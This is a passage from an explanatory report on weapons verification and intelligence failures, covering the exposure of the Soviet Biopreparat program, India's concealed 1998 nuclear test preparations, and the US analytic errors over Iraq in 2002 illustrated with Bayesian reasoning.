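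On May 14, 1990, the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. They kept it private, apparently because their governments did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev while he was negotiating over Germany and nuclear weapons. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a letter about the program. Hoffman describes the letter as very selective and as evidence that Soviet officials were lying to their own president. But according to Zilinskas, Gorbachev already knew something about the program, because he had approved a secret decree in 1987 to scale it back gradually.

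Two days after Zaikov's letter, the US secretary of state, James Baker, raised the matter with Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, as they drove to see a monastery in Zagorsk, a town with a military virus institute nearby. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would check. On August 1 he told Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons, using talking points that officials had drafted in Zaikov's office. Alibek later recalled delivering one of the false replies to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who told him he knew none of it was true.

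After long negotiations, a British and American team visited Biopreparat institutes in January 1991 and left even more suspicious, according to Hoffman. During the visit, a scientist at Vector told David Kelly, a British inspector, that the institute was working with smallpox. The World Health Organization had authorized only two laboratories to keep the virus, and Vector was not then one of them.

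In December 1991 Alibek joined a return visit to former American weapons sites. He later said he had expected to find an active program but found abandoned buildings. The Soviet Union dissolved that month. Yeltsin admitted to British and American officials that his predecessors had lied, and on April 11, 1992, he publicly confirmed the Soviet program and ordered an end to it.

Alibek defected in the autumn of 1992. Pasechnik had exposed the program three years earlier, and Yeltsin had already admitted it, so Alibek's main contribution was to describe it as someone who had worked near the top. His information also helped convince Britain and the United States that offensive work was continuing despite Yeltsin's order. Christopher Davis records that the two governments were still challenging Russia about it in 1993. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials have again claimed that the Soviet program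 was purely defensive.

### Why confirmation was so difficult

A plant that makes biological weapons gives off few physical traces, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to look for them. Even a visitor inside the plant may not be able to tell that it makes weapons. The US State Department defines a biological warfare program as a "leadership-approved effort" intended to acquire or keep agents for use as weapons, and equipment is only indirect evidence of approval or intent.

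| What a visitor finds | Lawful explanation | Evidence that is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures of anthrax or plague | Vaccine or public health research | What the institute wants them for |
| A very large fermentation plant | Vaccines or other medical products | Whether anyone needs that much product |
| An idle production line | Spare capacity or lack of money | A plan to start it in wartime |
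| Locked rooms and secret files | Defensive research | Who ordered the work, and why |

The Soviet Union had a prepared answer for nearly every row of the table. Idle plants were especially hard for inspectors to assess. Part of the Soviet plan was to produce agents in very large quantities once a war was approaching, so some plants had equipment but little or nothing illegal in stock. An inspector could have searched such a plant thoroughly without finding a weapons stockpile.

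Scale is the best physical clue to a hidden weapons program. A country can justify some capacity for making vaccines, but not for making hundreds of tons of a dangerous microbe. To judge scale, an inspector must know how much the country's medicine and farming could use. The Soviet planned economy made this harder, because factories often had capacity that no market would have supported. Some equipment, such as bomb-filling machines, has no peaceful use. The Soviet Union removed its filling machines between 1989 and 1991, as foreign visits became more likely.

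The State Department's compliance report (2025) describes the same difficulty with Iran today. American officials write that they still cannot easily tell some of Iran's permitted medical and defensive research from work the convention would prohibit. They also do not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open.

### Whether only an insider could have exposed it

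Outsiders correctly suspected Soviet biological weapons work before any defector from the program came forward. They suspected it in 1975, four years before Sverdlovsk and fourteen before Pasechnik defected. In January 1984, the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention. The history therefore supports only part of the usual lesson that insiders alone could have exposed Biopreparat.

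Outsiders did not understand Biopreparat before Pasechnik described it, and there is little sign that they were about to. Its buildings looked suited to its official civilian purpose, and some of its civilian work was real. Western governments learned from his account which institutes mattered, and it gave them enough confidence to confront Gorbachev. The 1991 visitors also learned from it where to go.

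Sverdlovsk is a partial exception. Meselson's team proved the leak with interviews, a map and old weather records, none of which required a defector from the weapons program. But the team also needed tissue samples that local doctors had hidden from the KGB, and it could enter the city only after the Soviet Union fell. If foreign doctors could have traveled there freely in 1979, they could probably have shown within weeks that the anthrax had come through the air. That would have exposed one military plant, but not the purpose of 52 civilian sites.

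Several people from Biopreparat defected or talked, and historians now know a good deal about it. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the Ministry of Defense had yet spoken truthfully about the military half of the program, and that its work was still mostly unknown. This contrast suggests that insiders are important, but the comparison is rough because foreign inspectors never got into the main military institutes either. Either informants or visits might explain why more is known about Biopreparat.

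Western governments needed an insider to learn what Biopreparat was, but they still had to check what insiders told them. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the military planned to use the weapons, so what they told interviewers about those plans was partly guesswork. Christopher Davis wrote in 1999 that intercontinental missiles with plague warheads had been available before 1985, and Alibek made similar claims. Later research found that the Soviet Union had never completed such a weapon.

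### The trilateral visits and the 2001 protocol

The first serious attempt at verification began in September 1992, when Russia, Britain and the United States signed a statement in Moscow. In it, Russia admitted the Soviet violation and promised access to its sites, eventually including military ones. Visits between 1992 and 1994 strengthened the British and American belief that the Soviet program had been offensive, but the visitors never reached the military institutes.

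The agreement failed partly because it gave Russia equal rights to inspect sites in the other two countries. Russian negotiators insisted on settling detailed rules and definitions before anyone could enter a military site, arguing that the lack of such rules had led to false accusations after earlier visits. They also demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. Some of these demands would have been fair in an ordinary negotiation, but Russia had admitted a violation, and it used each unsettled point to delay the visits that mattered most. Yeltsin kept the officials who had run the old program in their jobs, and by 1996 the process had collapsed.

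Members of the convention also tried to give it a permanent inspection system. Government experts studied possible methods from 1991 to 1994, and negotiators worked on a legally binding protocol from 1995. Their draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and plants, and would have created an organization to visit them and investigate suspicious outbreaks or sites. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the approach behind it. The Bush administration argued that inspections would not catch determined cheats and would expose biodefense work and commercial secrets.

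Biopreparat gives that argument some support. Its managers could have declared their institutes, shown visitors the civilian laboratories and explained the closed rooms as defensive work. Inspectors on a routine visit would probably have gone no further, and the Soviet government could then have cited a clean inspection.

But the protocol's opponents seem to have asked too much of it. The 1991 team didn't find a weapon, but it learned enough from a few visits to make the official story much harder to believe. A right to investigate outbreaks would have been useful in 1979. The prospect of inspection also affected Soviet behavior. In late 1986 the Politburo began planning to destroy its biological stockpiles and filling lines, partly because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors onto Soviet territory. Advanced research continued, and with the stockpiles and filling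 lines gone, inspectors had less to find.

The convention still has no inspectorate. Its members agreed at their 2022 review conference to hold annual meetings from 2023 to 2026, according to UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). Since 1987 they have also exchanged yearly reports on their laboratories and past programs. Nobody checks these reports, and many states do not send one. In 2024 a little over 110 of the 186 members did. The Soviet Union claimed in its reports that it had only a defensive program.

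Failing to report is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* points out that five of the 32 NATO members submitted no report in 2026, including Germany, which had never missed a year before. The council, a Moscow think tank, writes that this reinforces Russian suspicions of a German weapons program in Ukraine, but a missing report is much too little to support them.

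### Russia's compliance today

The State Department's April 2025 report states that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons program and is violating Articles I and II of the convention. Article II requires members to destroy old weapons or convert them to peaceful use. The report, which covers 2024, concludes that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program and can now produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes. Biden administration officials prepared the report, according to The Washington Times (2025), and it came out three months after they left office.

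The public evidence is weaker than the conclusion. Russia has never fully declared the Soviet program, its law punishes people who reveal details, and it tells other members each year that it has "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research. It is spending millions of dollars to renovate the military virus institute at Sergiyev Posad, the town that Baker and Shevardnadze visited when it was called Zagorsk. All of this would be expected from an offensive program, but a secretive defensive one might look the same. The claim that Russia can deploy such weapons presumably depends on classified intelligence. Zilinskas had already concluded in 2016 that parts of the Soviet offensive program continued in Russia, but he wrote only that they might become the basis for a new generation of the program.

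In February 2026 several European governments reported that someone had used epibatidine, a poison found in South American frogs, to kill the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison, and they blamed the Russian state. *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano, 2026) counts the episode among recent misuses of biotechnology. The United States accepted the finding as credible, and Stricker (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, wrote that American law might require the government to issue its own determination within 60 days. Even if the finding is right, it is weak evidence of a military program, because a murder takes a tiny amount of poison and the KGB ran its poisons work separately from Biopreparat.

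A death in Siberia later that year showed that outsiders can still do little more than ask for information. *Nearly 200 People Under Observation After Irkutsk Lab Worker Dies From Plague* (The Moscow Times, October 2, 2026) reported the death of a laboratory worker, citing Russian media and a regional leader. Three days later, the official account was that an employee of a plague research institute had caught pneumonia of unknown cause (ABC News, *Russian report says Siberian plague institute worker fell ill*, 2026). The State Department formally asked Moscow for more information (Knox, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*, 2026).

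No public evidence connects the death at the closed institute to weapons, though the changing explanations for it will remind many people of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union built more than 100 anti-plague facilities, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Growth of the Anti-Plague System during the Soviet Period* describes them as doing both public health and weapons-related work. Plague occurs naturally in parts of Siberia, so a laboratory there has good reason to study it.

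Russia makes accusations of its own. In June 2026 its Defense Ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported its claims about military biological work at US-funded laboratories in Ukraine, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry cited a map of laboratories that had studied microbes including those that cause plague and anthrax. Public health laboratories in many countries study the same microbes, so the map does not show a weapons program. Soviet documents from 1953 also show that Moscow's earlier accusations of American germ warfare in Korea were fraudulent. The convention's members have no inspectors to send, so they can do little to settle either country's claims.

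## India in 1998: hiding preparations for a test

India had much less to hide in 1998 than Iraq or the Soviet Union had. Foreign governments had known for 24 years that it could explode a nuclear device, and American satellites regularly photographed the desert range where it would test one. India had to conceal only the last step, about seven weeks of preparation at that range. It succeeded, and an Indian test surprised the United States for the second time.

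### The 1974 test and its review

India exploded its first device on May 18, 1974, near Pokhran in the Thar Desert, and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". American officials had received hints for more than two years, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). In January 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau warned that India could prepare a test in secret, perhaps in an abandoned mine, and might well go undetected because the United States was putting so little effort into looking. In June a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told the Americans that India had decided to test and named the Thar Desert as the site. Indian scientists had started building the components only weeks earlier. American officials discounted Murata's report because it was not the official view of Japan's Foreign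 Ministry.

That August, a joint estimate by the intelligence agencies put the chances of an Indian decision to test at "roughly even". In 1973 John Pinajian, the US Atomic Energy Commission's representative in India, became suspicious because Indian officials kept him out of their main nuclear research center. Nobody followed up on his suspicions, and in January 1974 the American embassy thought an early test was less likely than in previous years.

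The Intelligence Community Staff's classified review, *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974), mainly blamed low priority and poor communication. Reporting on the subject fell off in the 20 months before the test, and each office assumed that "the other guy" was looking for hard evidence of India's intentions. Analysts requested satellite photographs but never asked the government's photo interpreters to examine them.

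The reviewers also thought the 1972 estimate should have put the odds at 60–40 in favor of a decision to test, but that correction would probably have changed little. The failure to examine the photographs may have mattered more, because they could have shown activity at the site. Two years later, the Intelligence Community Staff's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Intelligence Community* (1976) concluded that the review's recommendations had had little effect.

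### The photograph shown in 1995

Indian scientists kept asking for permission to test again. According to *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005), Indira Gandhi gave it in 1982 or 1983 but withdrew it within 24 hours, apparently without the United States finding out.

In late 1995 American satellites photographed test preparations at Pokhran, though the pictures were hard to interpret. In emails published by Burr (2013), American officials puzzled over cables that seemed to change shape from one day to the next and called the evidence "clear as mud". In December the US ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a satellite photograph to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao's principal secretary and warned that a test would backfire. President Clinton telephoned Rao, and India did not test.

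American pressure may not have been what prevented a test. Burr concludes that Rao had authorized the preparations but was not going to go through with a test. A State Department analyst had suggested the same in January 1996, writing that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists get ready and then refuse them. But Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review of the 1998 failure, believed that American pressure had probably averted a test, according to the CIA (1998) transcript of his press conference.

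By showing India the photograph, the United States may have delayed a test by 29 months, but India also learned from it what had exposed its preparations. If Rao never meant to test, the United States gave away useful information about its satellites for little benefit.

### How India hid the 1998 preparations

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, wanted India to be an open nuclear power. Its leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, first became prime minister in May 1996 and authorized a test almost at once. Scientists had placed at least one device in a shaft when Vajpayee called off the test because his government was about to fall. American intelligence reportedly noticed activity at the site but missed the device.

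Vajpayee returned to office on March 19, 1998. The next day he told the scientists to get ready, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state* (2001), and he gave the final order in the second week of April. India then had to hide the preparations from several kinds of intelligence gathering at once.

India guarded against human sources by telling very few people. Cohen (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons and Conflict in South Asia*, attributes the decision to "four or five men". The defense minister, George Fernandes, was not one of them, so an informant in his office could have sincerely reported that no test was planned. Scientists traveled to Pokhran in small groups under false names, after telling colleagues they were going to a conference or seminar. At the site they wore army fatigues to look like maintenance troops in photographs, according to Clark (2021),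 in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*.

To defeat eavesdroppers, the teams used code words on the range's communications. They called one shaft "White House" and another "Taj Mahal".

Satellites were a harder problem because India could not move its test range. Army engineers did much of the work at night and returned heavy equipment to the same parking spots by dawn, so that it would seem not to have moved. They shaped piles of sand to look like natural dunes. They also buried the cables, which had attracted a lot of attention in 1995, and put the desert plants back on top.

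India could also work out when the satellites would pass. In *India evaded sypsats?*, Thomson (1998) calculated the times from orbital data on public websites and noted that people had tracked such satellites for decades with little more than stopwatches and binoculars. The five satellites he considered left gaps of three to seven hours, usually twice a day. The explosions came 1.75 hours after one pass and 2.5 hours before the next.

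Timing cannot be the whole explanation, however. On the last night, engineers lowered the largest device into its shaft and finished sealing the shaft at 4 a.m. According to Thomson's list, satellites passed over the site five times between 8:30 p.m. and 4 a.m. Either the darkness and disguise hid the work, or nobody looked closely at the pictures in time.

According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, India tested on May 11 because it was the earliest practical date. The scientists needed 30 days' notice, and India's president, who knew nothing of the plan, would be abroad until May 10. Testing before the president's trip would have forced one of the chief scientists to miss his daughter's wedding on April 27, and people would have noticed his absence. Some press reports said instead that India had chosen May because sandstorms would blind the satellites.

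India also misled diplomats. Bill Richardson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, visited New Delhi on April 14, several days after the decision. Vajpayee knowingly misled him by telling him not to worry and describing a planned review of defense policy, which observers expected to take years. Other ministers and officials gave similar assurances, which some of them may have believed.

The secrecy was imperfect. Singh writes in *Nuclear friends get engaged for good* that a Sikh community newspaper in Toronto reported details of the preparations several days before the test. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan told ABC (1998) that Pakistan's prime minister had written to President Clinton on April 3 to warn of an Indian test. When a reporter asked Jeremiah about Pakistan's warnings, he replied that Pakistan had been giving them since about 1974. After 24 years of such warnings, the US government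 had some excuse for ignoring this one.

### The alleged diversion at the missile range

Clark adds that India staged a diversion at Chandipur, a missile range on the east coast more than a thousand miles from Pokhran. By this account, India first prepared to test a surface-to-air missile there, which would not have interested the Americans much, and then brought in extra equipment to make them expect a test of the Agni, an intermediate-range ballistic missile. American satellites reportedly concentrated on Chandipur and took few or no pictures of the nuclear site.

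Clark relies on articles that the *Indian Express* and *The New York Times* published within two weeks of the tests. At his press conference, Jeremiah said of the story, "I wouldn't give too much credence to that report."

Jeremiah is more convincing on this point. He had access to the classified record, and he readily admitted other failures that were just as embarrassing. An official also told Gertz (1998), in *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise*, that the United States had been watching Pokhran on "a fairly regular basis", which fits badly with the story. India may have tried the trick, but it probably did not need it to hide the preparations.

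### The Jeremiah review

India set off three nuclear devices at 3:43 p.m. on May 11, which was 6:13 a.m. in Washington. Seismometers around the world recorded the shock, but senior American officials learned of it from television. In Brookings' *The Lost Half Century* (2004), Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, recalls hearing the news from the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, whose deputy had heard it from CNN. Talbott called the deputy director of the CIA for details, but the deputy director had not yet heard the news.

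CIA Director George Tenet asked Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah described his findings to reporters on June 2, but the full report was still classified years later.

His main criticism was that both intelligence analysts and policymakers had assumed the BJP "would behave as we behave" and drop a campaign promise once it was in power and saw the consequences. The party's manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", according to *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998). Vajpayee had already ordered the tests by April 13, when, according to Richelson, a CIA paper barely mentioned nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of policy was imminent.

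This was the "mirror imaging" that Kay had blamed in the case of Iraq. Best describes it as a tendency to dismiss actions that seem irrational, but India's decision was not obviously irrational. Fair argues that Indian officials thought waiting was becoming riskier because they expected the new treaty banning nuclear tests to make testing much harder after September 1999. American officials had considered what India would lose by testing, such as trade, aid and a visit from Clinton, but had given little thought to the losses India expected if it held off.

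The analysts had some basis for their assumption. India had gone 24 years without a test, and Indira Gandhi, Rao and Inder Gujral had all refused in the end to let the scientists conduct another. But American diplomats had noticed that Vajpayee was different. In August 1996 he asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy reported that he seemed to favor testing and that American arguments would not change his mind.

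Jeremiah also found that the agencies had put too few people on the problem. Only one analyst was regularly assigned to it. Satellites collected far more pictures than anyone could study, so many ended up, in his words, "on the cutting room floor". The United States also had few human sources.

Some evidence of the test arrived in time. Diamond (1998) reported that the first clear signs appeared late on the Sunday night before the explosions, when none of the imagery analysts responsible for India was on alert. Recent pictures had shown nothing unusual. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, one analyst apparently spotted suspicious activity about six hours before the test and was waiting for someone to review his findings when India announced it. India had planned to fire at about 9 a.m. local time and did so more than six hours late, but the delay still did not lead to a warning.

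For the review, Jeremiah had ten analysts study the evidence for about five days. They could piece together signs that something was happening, but they knew what they were looking for. Pokhran had been busy on and off since the early 1990s, so an analyst in May 1998 had to notice a small increase in familiar activity.

When a reporter asked Jeremiah how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much was India's success in keeping a secret, he answered, "About equal." The two are hard to separate, because a well-disguised site takes longer to understand and only one analyst had the job. The Federation of American Scientists (1998) was more critical, arguing that even if India had hidden every physical sign, analysts should have judged from the change of government that a test had become much more likely and that India would try to conceal it.

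### The same failures in 1974 and 1998

Richelson calls the explanations for the two surprises "strikingly similar". The main differences are that in 1998 India concealed its work much more carefully and American analysts had more reason to expect a test.

| | Findings on 1974 | Findings on 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | India ranked low, and reporting fell off for 20 months | "Rogue states" and military commanders came first |
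| Coordination | Each office left the search for hard evidence to another | Agencies were willing to cooperate, but their collection was poorly coordinated |
| Satellite pictures | Analysts requested them but never had them examined | Satellites took more than analysts could study |
| India's intentions | Analysts concentrated on what India could do | Analysts assumed that India would reason as Washington did |

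Agencies repeated these mistakes partly because they follow the interests of the officials they serve. The Nixon White House cared much more about Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union, and the Clinton administration was occupied with Iraq, the Balkans and the Middle East. A second analyst for Pokhran would have cost a tiny fraction of the 1998 intelligence budget, which Best puts at $26.7 billion. But the same was true of hundreds of other sites, and the agencies had to choose among them without knowing which one would surprise them.

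In *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence*, Tenet (1998) accepted all of Jeremiah's recommendations, including one to bring in outside experts to challenge the analysts' assumptions. Many of the other recommendations repeated advice from two major reviews in 1996. Congress had already passed a law based on that advice, but the government had been slow to carry it out.

### Acting on intelligence teaches the target how to hide

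Wisner's photograph illustrates the problem that Carnegie and Carson (2019) describe in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. A government that discovers a violation often wants to reveal it so that others will believe the charge and act. But the evidence may reveal how the government collected it, and the target can then close off that source. According to Clark, Indian officials had asked Wisner why the United States expected a test. If he had shown them nothing, they could have denied planning one.

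Publicity creates further problems. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing nuclear violations can weaken the rules, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened. American officials had similar worries in 1995 and wanted to keep the matter private, partly because Rao would find it harder to back down in public and partly because Pakistan might react. *The New York Times* published the story anyway on December 15.

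Carnegie and Carson propose giving the evidence to an international body that can protect it. Using data on all known cases of nuclear proliferation, they found that governments shared more intelligence once the IAEA became better at keeping it secret, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Inspectors also gained wider powers in the 1990s, so better secrecy may not be the only cause. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) likewise considers such sharing risky for both sides but critical to verification.

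This would not have helped much with India, because India had no treaty obligation for the IAEA to enforce. The United States had to persuade the Indian government, which was also the government it most needed to hide its methods from.

Jeremiah did not think Wisner should have kept the photograph secret. He thought the disclosures, some of them in the press, had probably hurt American monitoring "a little bit". But he also thought intelligence is worth having only if governments use it. In his view, a government that reveals one way of spotting a test should then find others, and it need not show everything it has.

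It should also trust its old method less. As a hypothetical example, suppose analysts put the chance that India is preparing a test at 20 percent, and satellites would catch nine out of ten preparations. If the pictures show nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent. But if India learns enough to hide from the satellites seven times out of ten, the same pictures should lower the chance only to about 15 percent. American officials in 1998 seem to have drawn nearly the opposite lesson from 1995. Several told Fair that the earlier success had made them more confident that India would not test.

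### Whether a warning would have helped

A reporter asked Jeremiah whether the United States could have averted the 1998 tests with proper intelligence. He said that in his personal opinion it could not, because India would not have turned back.

John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists disagreed at the time, telling Gertz that a warning would have let policymakers take diplomatic or other steps to prevent the test. But the officials Fair interviewed in 1999 mostly shared Jeremiah's view. One experienced diplomat said that India's reasons were strategic, and doubted that Washington would have tried to change them by confronting China over its help to Pakistan's nuclear program.

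Pakistan's tests also support Jeremiah's view. After India's tests, American analysts correctly expected Pakistan to follow. Clinton announced sanctions against India on May 13, which showed Pakistan the penalties it would face for testing. Pakistan tested on May 28 and again on May 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*. Seventeen days of warning were not enough to stop Pakistan, though the comparison is imperfect because Pakistan had a stronger reason to test once India had done so.

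A warning can be useful even when it cannot prevent the event. Fair mainly criticizes the United States for having no plan for the aftermath, and in particular for preparing nothing to reassure Pakistan. The officials she interviewed knew of no exercise that had considered what to do if India tested.

Officials could have planned for Pakistan's reaction without knowing the date of India's test. They needed only strategic warning, which the government had. Fair argues that the tests should have been a tactical surprise at most. The BJP had published its intentions, and Richard Celeste, who succeeded Wisner as ambassador, had warned the Defense Department that India might test in perhaps a year.

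## How analysts weigh incomplete evidence, and the error over Iraq in 2002

American analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, and in 1998 they did not notice India's test preparations in time. In 2002 they made the opposite mistake and judged that Iraq was rebuilding weapons programs it had abandoned. In all three cases they worked from fragments, such as a purchase, a photograph or an informant's story. How much a fragment should change an analyst's mind depends on how much more likely it is to turn up if the program exists than if it doesn't.

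### Bayes' rule in small numbers

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, turns that comparison into a calculation:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the program exists, divided by the chance of seeing it if the program does not exist.

Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a state has a secret program, or odds of 1 to 19. An informant then reports the program, and such a report is six times as likely if the program exists as if it doesn't. The odds rise to 6 to 19, a probability of 24 percent. A similar report from a second, independent informant multiplies the odds by six again, to 36 to 19, or 65 percent.

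If the second report comes from the same informant, the probability stays at about 24 percent, because someone who has told a story once will probably repeat it whether or not it is true. An analyst who thought four reports from one informant came from four different people would put the probability at 99 percent.

The rule also shows how much an unsuccessful search should lower the analyst's estimate. Suppose the analyst starts with a 50 percent probability that a program exists, and a search then finds nothing. The probability falls to 41 percent if the search had a 30 percent chance of finding a real program, and to 9 percent if it had a 90 percent chance.

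Even if the state could hide a program so well that a search had only a 5 percent chance of finding it, an empty search would lower the probability that the program exists from 50 percent to 49. An analyst may reasonably ignore so small a change, but an empty search is evidence of a program only if searches come up empty more often when a program exists than when none does.

### The October 2002 estimate

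In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. Senator Richard Durbin had asked for it on September 9. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks, although an estimate on such a subject normally takes several months.

The most detailed public account of what went wrong is *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the WMD Commission's March 2005 report to President Bush. The commission, chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, compared the estimate with what the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) learned after the invasion.

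| Subject | The agencies' judgment in October 2002 | What ISG found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its program and would probably have a weapon within the decade | Iraq ended the program in 1991 and did not try to restart it |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile plants to make them | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992, and had no mobile plants |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991, with no credible sign of later production |
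| Drones | Iraq probably meant them to spread biological agents | Iraq wanted them for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Missiles | Some exceeded the UN's range limit, and Iraq had kept some Scuds | The range judgment was right, but Iraq had no Scuds left |

The agencies had "moderate confidence" in the nuclear judgment and "high confidence" in the biological one.

### What analysts learned from 1991

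In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. In 1991 inspectors uncovered a huge enrichment program that outsiders had missed. Over the following decade, analysts looked for signs that Iraq had restarted the program and repeatedly reported that they had no firm evidence of it. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but they could not tell whether that period had already begun. As late as December 2000 they wrote that Iraq did not seem to have taken major steps to restart the program. During 2002 they worried about being surprised again, as they had been in 1991.

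This history gave analysts good reason to start from a higher probability and to put less weight on searches that found nothing, because a state that has hidden one program is more likely to hide another. Although the WMD Commission did not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq, it objected that they came to presume Iraq had weapons and to require proof that it did not. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program.

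Such a source would have been very hard to find. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop work and destroy weapons. Iraqi generals and senior defense officials believed there was a plan to use chemical weapons, although they knew nothing about it themselves. Even an honest spy among them might have reported weapons that did not exist.

### The aluminum tubes

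The nuclear judgment depended mainly on one purchase. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminum alloy, and they later got samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought Iraq more likely wanted them for artillery rockets.

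Iraq already made such a rocket, the Nasser 81. Its tubes had the same dimensions as the ones Iraq was trying to buy, and Iraq had told the IAEA in 1996 that they were made of the same alloy. Iraq would therefore have had a good reason to order the tubes even without a nuclear program, so the likelihood ratio was probably not far above one.

Analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) asked the less useful question of whether the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge. Every agency agreed that they could, but not well. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this kind to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, but it was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000. An order that large made more sense for an army replacing the rockets it fires than for a secret enrichment plant.

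The CIA grew more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges because specialists at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center called their use in rockets "highly unlikely". Those specialists did not know the dimensions of Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket or the manufacturing tolerances of comparable American rockets. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency turned this down in early September 2002 because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

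Some details fit rockets poorly. Iraq demanded tighter tolerances for the tubes than its rocket makers had previously needed, but in the months before the war it accepted lower-quality tubes made at home. ISG's explanation was that engineers had tightened the specifications partly to improve accuracy and partly to look effective to a demanding boss. This explanation is a bit untidy, but it fits the evidence better than a centrifuge program, of which ISG found no trace.

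The agencies that judged Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program also did so for incompatible reasons. The CIA and DIA would not have reached that judgment without the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same judgment from other purchases, the movements of Iraqi scientists, and reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, which the other agencies gave little weight. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the judgment. Counting the agencies on each side would have hidden how much those in the majority disagreed about the main evidence.

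The Niger reports came from forged documents. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The IAEA recognized the forgery as soon as it reviewed the papers in early 2003. American officials had held the papers since October 2002, and the State Department's analysts had already warned that the documents looked doubtful.

### Curveball

The biological judgment depended mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. In early 2000 he began telling a foreign intelligence service about mobile plants that made biological weapons. That service shared what he said with the Americans but would not let them question him. By September 2001, DIA's human-intelligence branch had circulated almost 100 reports from him. The branch never tried to establish whether he was reliable, because it considered that the analysts' job.

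In the estimate, the agencies cited "multiple" sources for the mobile plants. One of them, Curveball, supplied 100 reports, which should have counted as roughly one piece of evidence because they all came from him. The other three sources supplied one report each. One of the three later took back his account. DIA had declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, and analysts began using it again in July.

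Analysts trusted Curveball largely because his descriptions were detailed and technically sound. Such detail is good evidence only if a liar would find it hard to supply, and Curveball, a chemical engineer, could have invented a plausible plant. A CIA officer who doubted him suspected that he had taken some of his information from public sources.

In April 2002 a second foreign service also told the CIA that some of Curveball's behavior was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said. That autumn, by one CIA division chief's account, an official of the service handling him called him "crazy" and possibly a fabricator. These doubts never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used Curveball's claims in a speech to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. Who failed to pass them on is still disputed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence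 Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, a CIA officer recalled warning George Tenet, the agency's director, by telephone, but Tenet did not remember it.

In January 2004, travel records showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq during the time he claimed to have been at a weapons plant. The CIA withdrew his reports that May.

### Conclusions built on other conclusions

Curveball also influenced the judgment about chemical weapons, although he had not reported on them. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been moving toward the view that Iraq was doing little work on chemical weapons. Curveball's story reversed that shift, because they reasoned that a state hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

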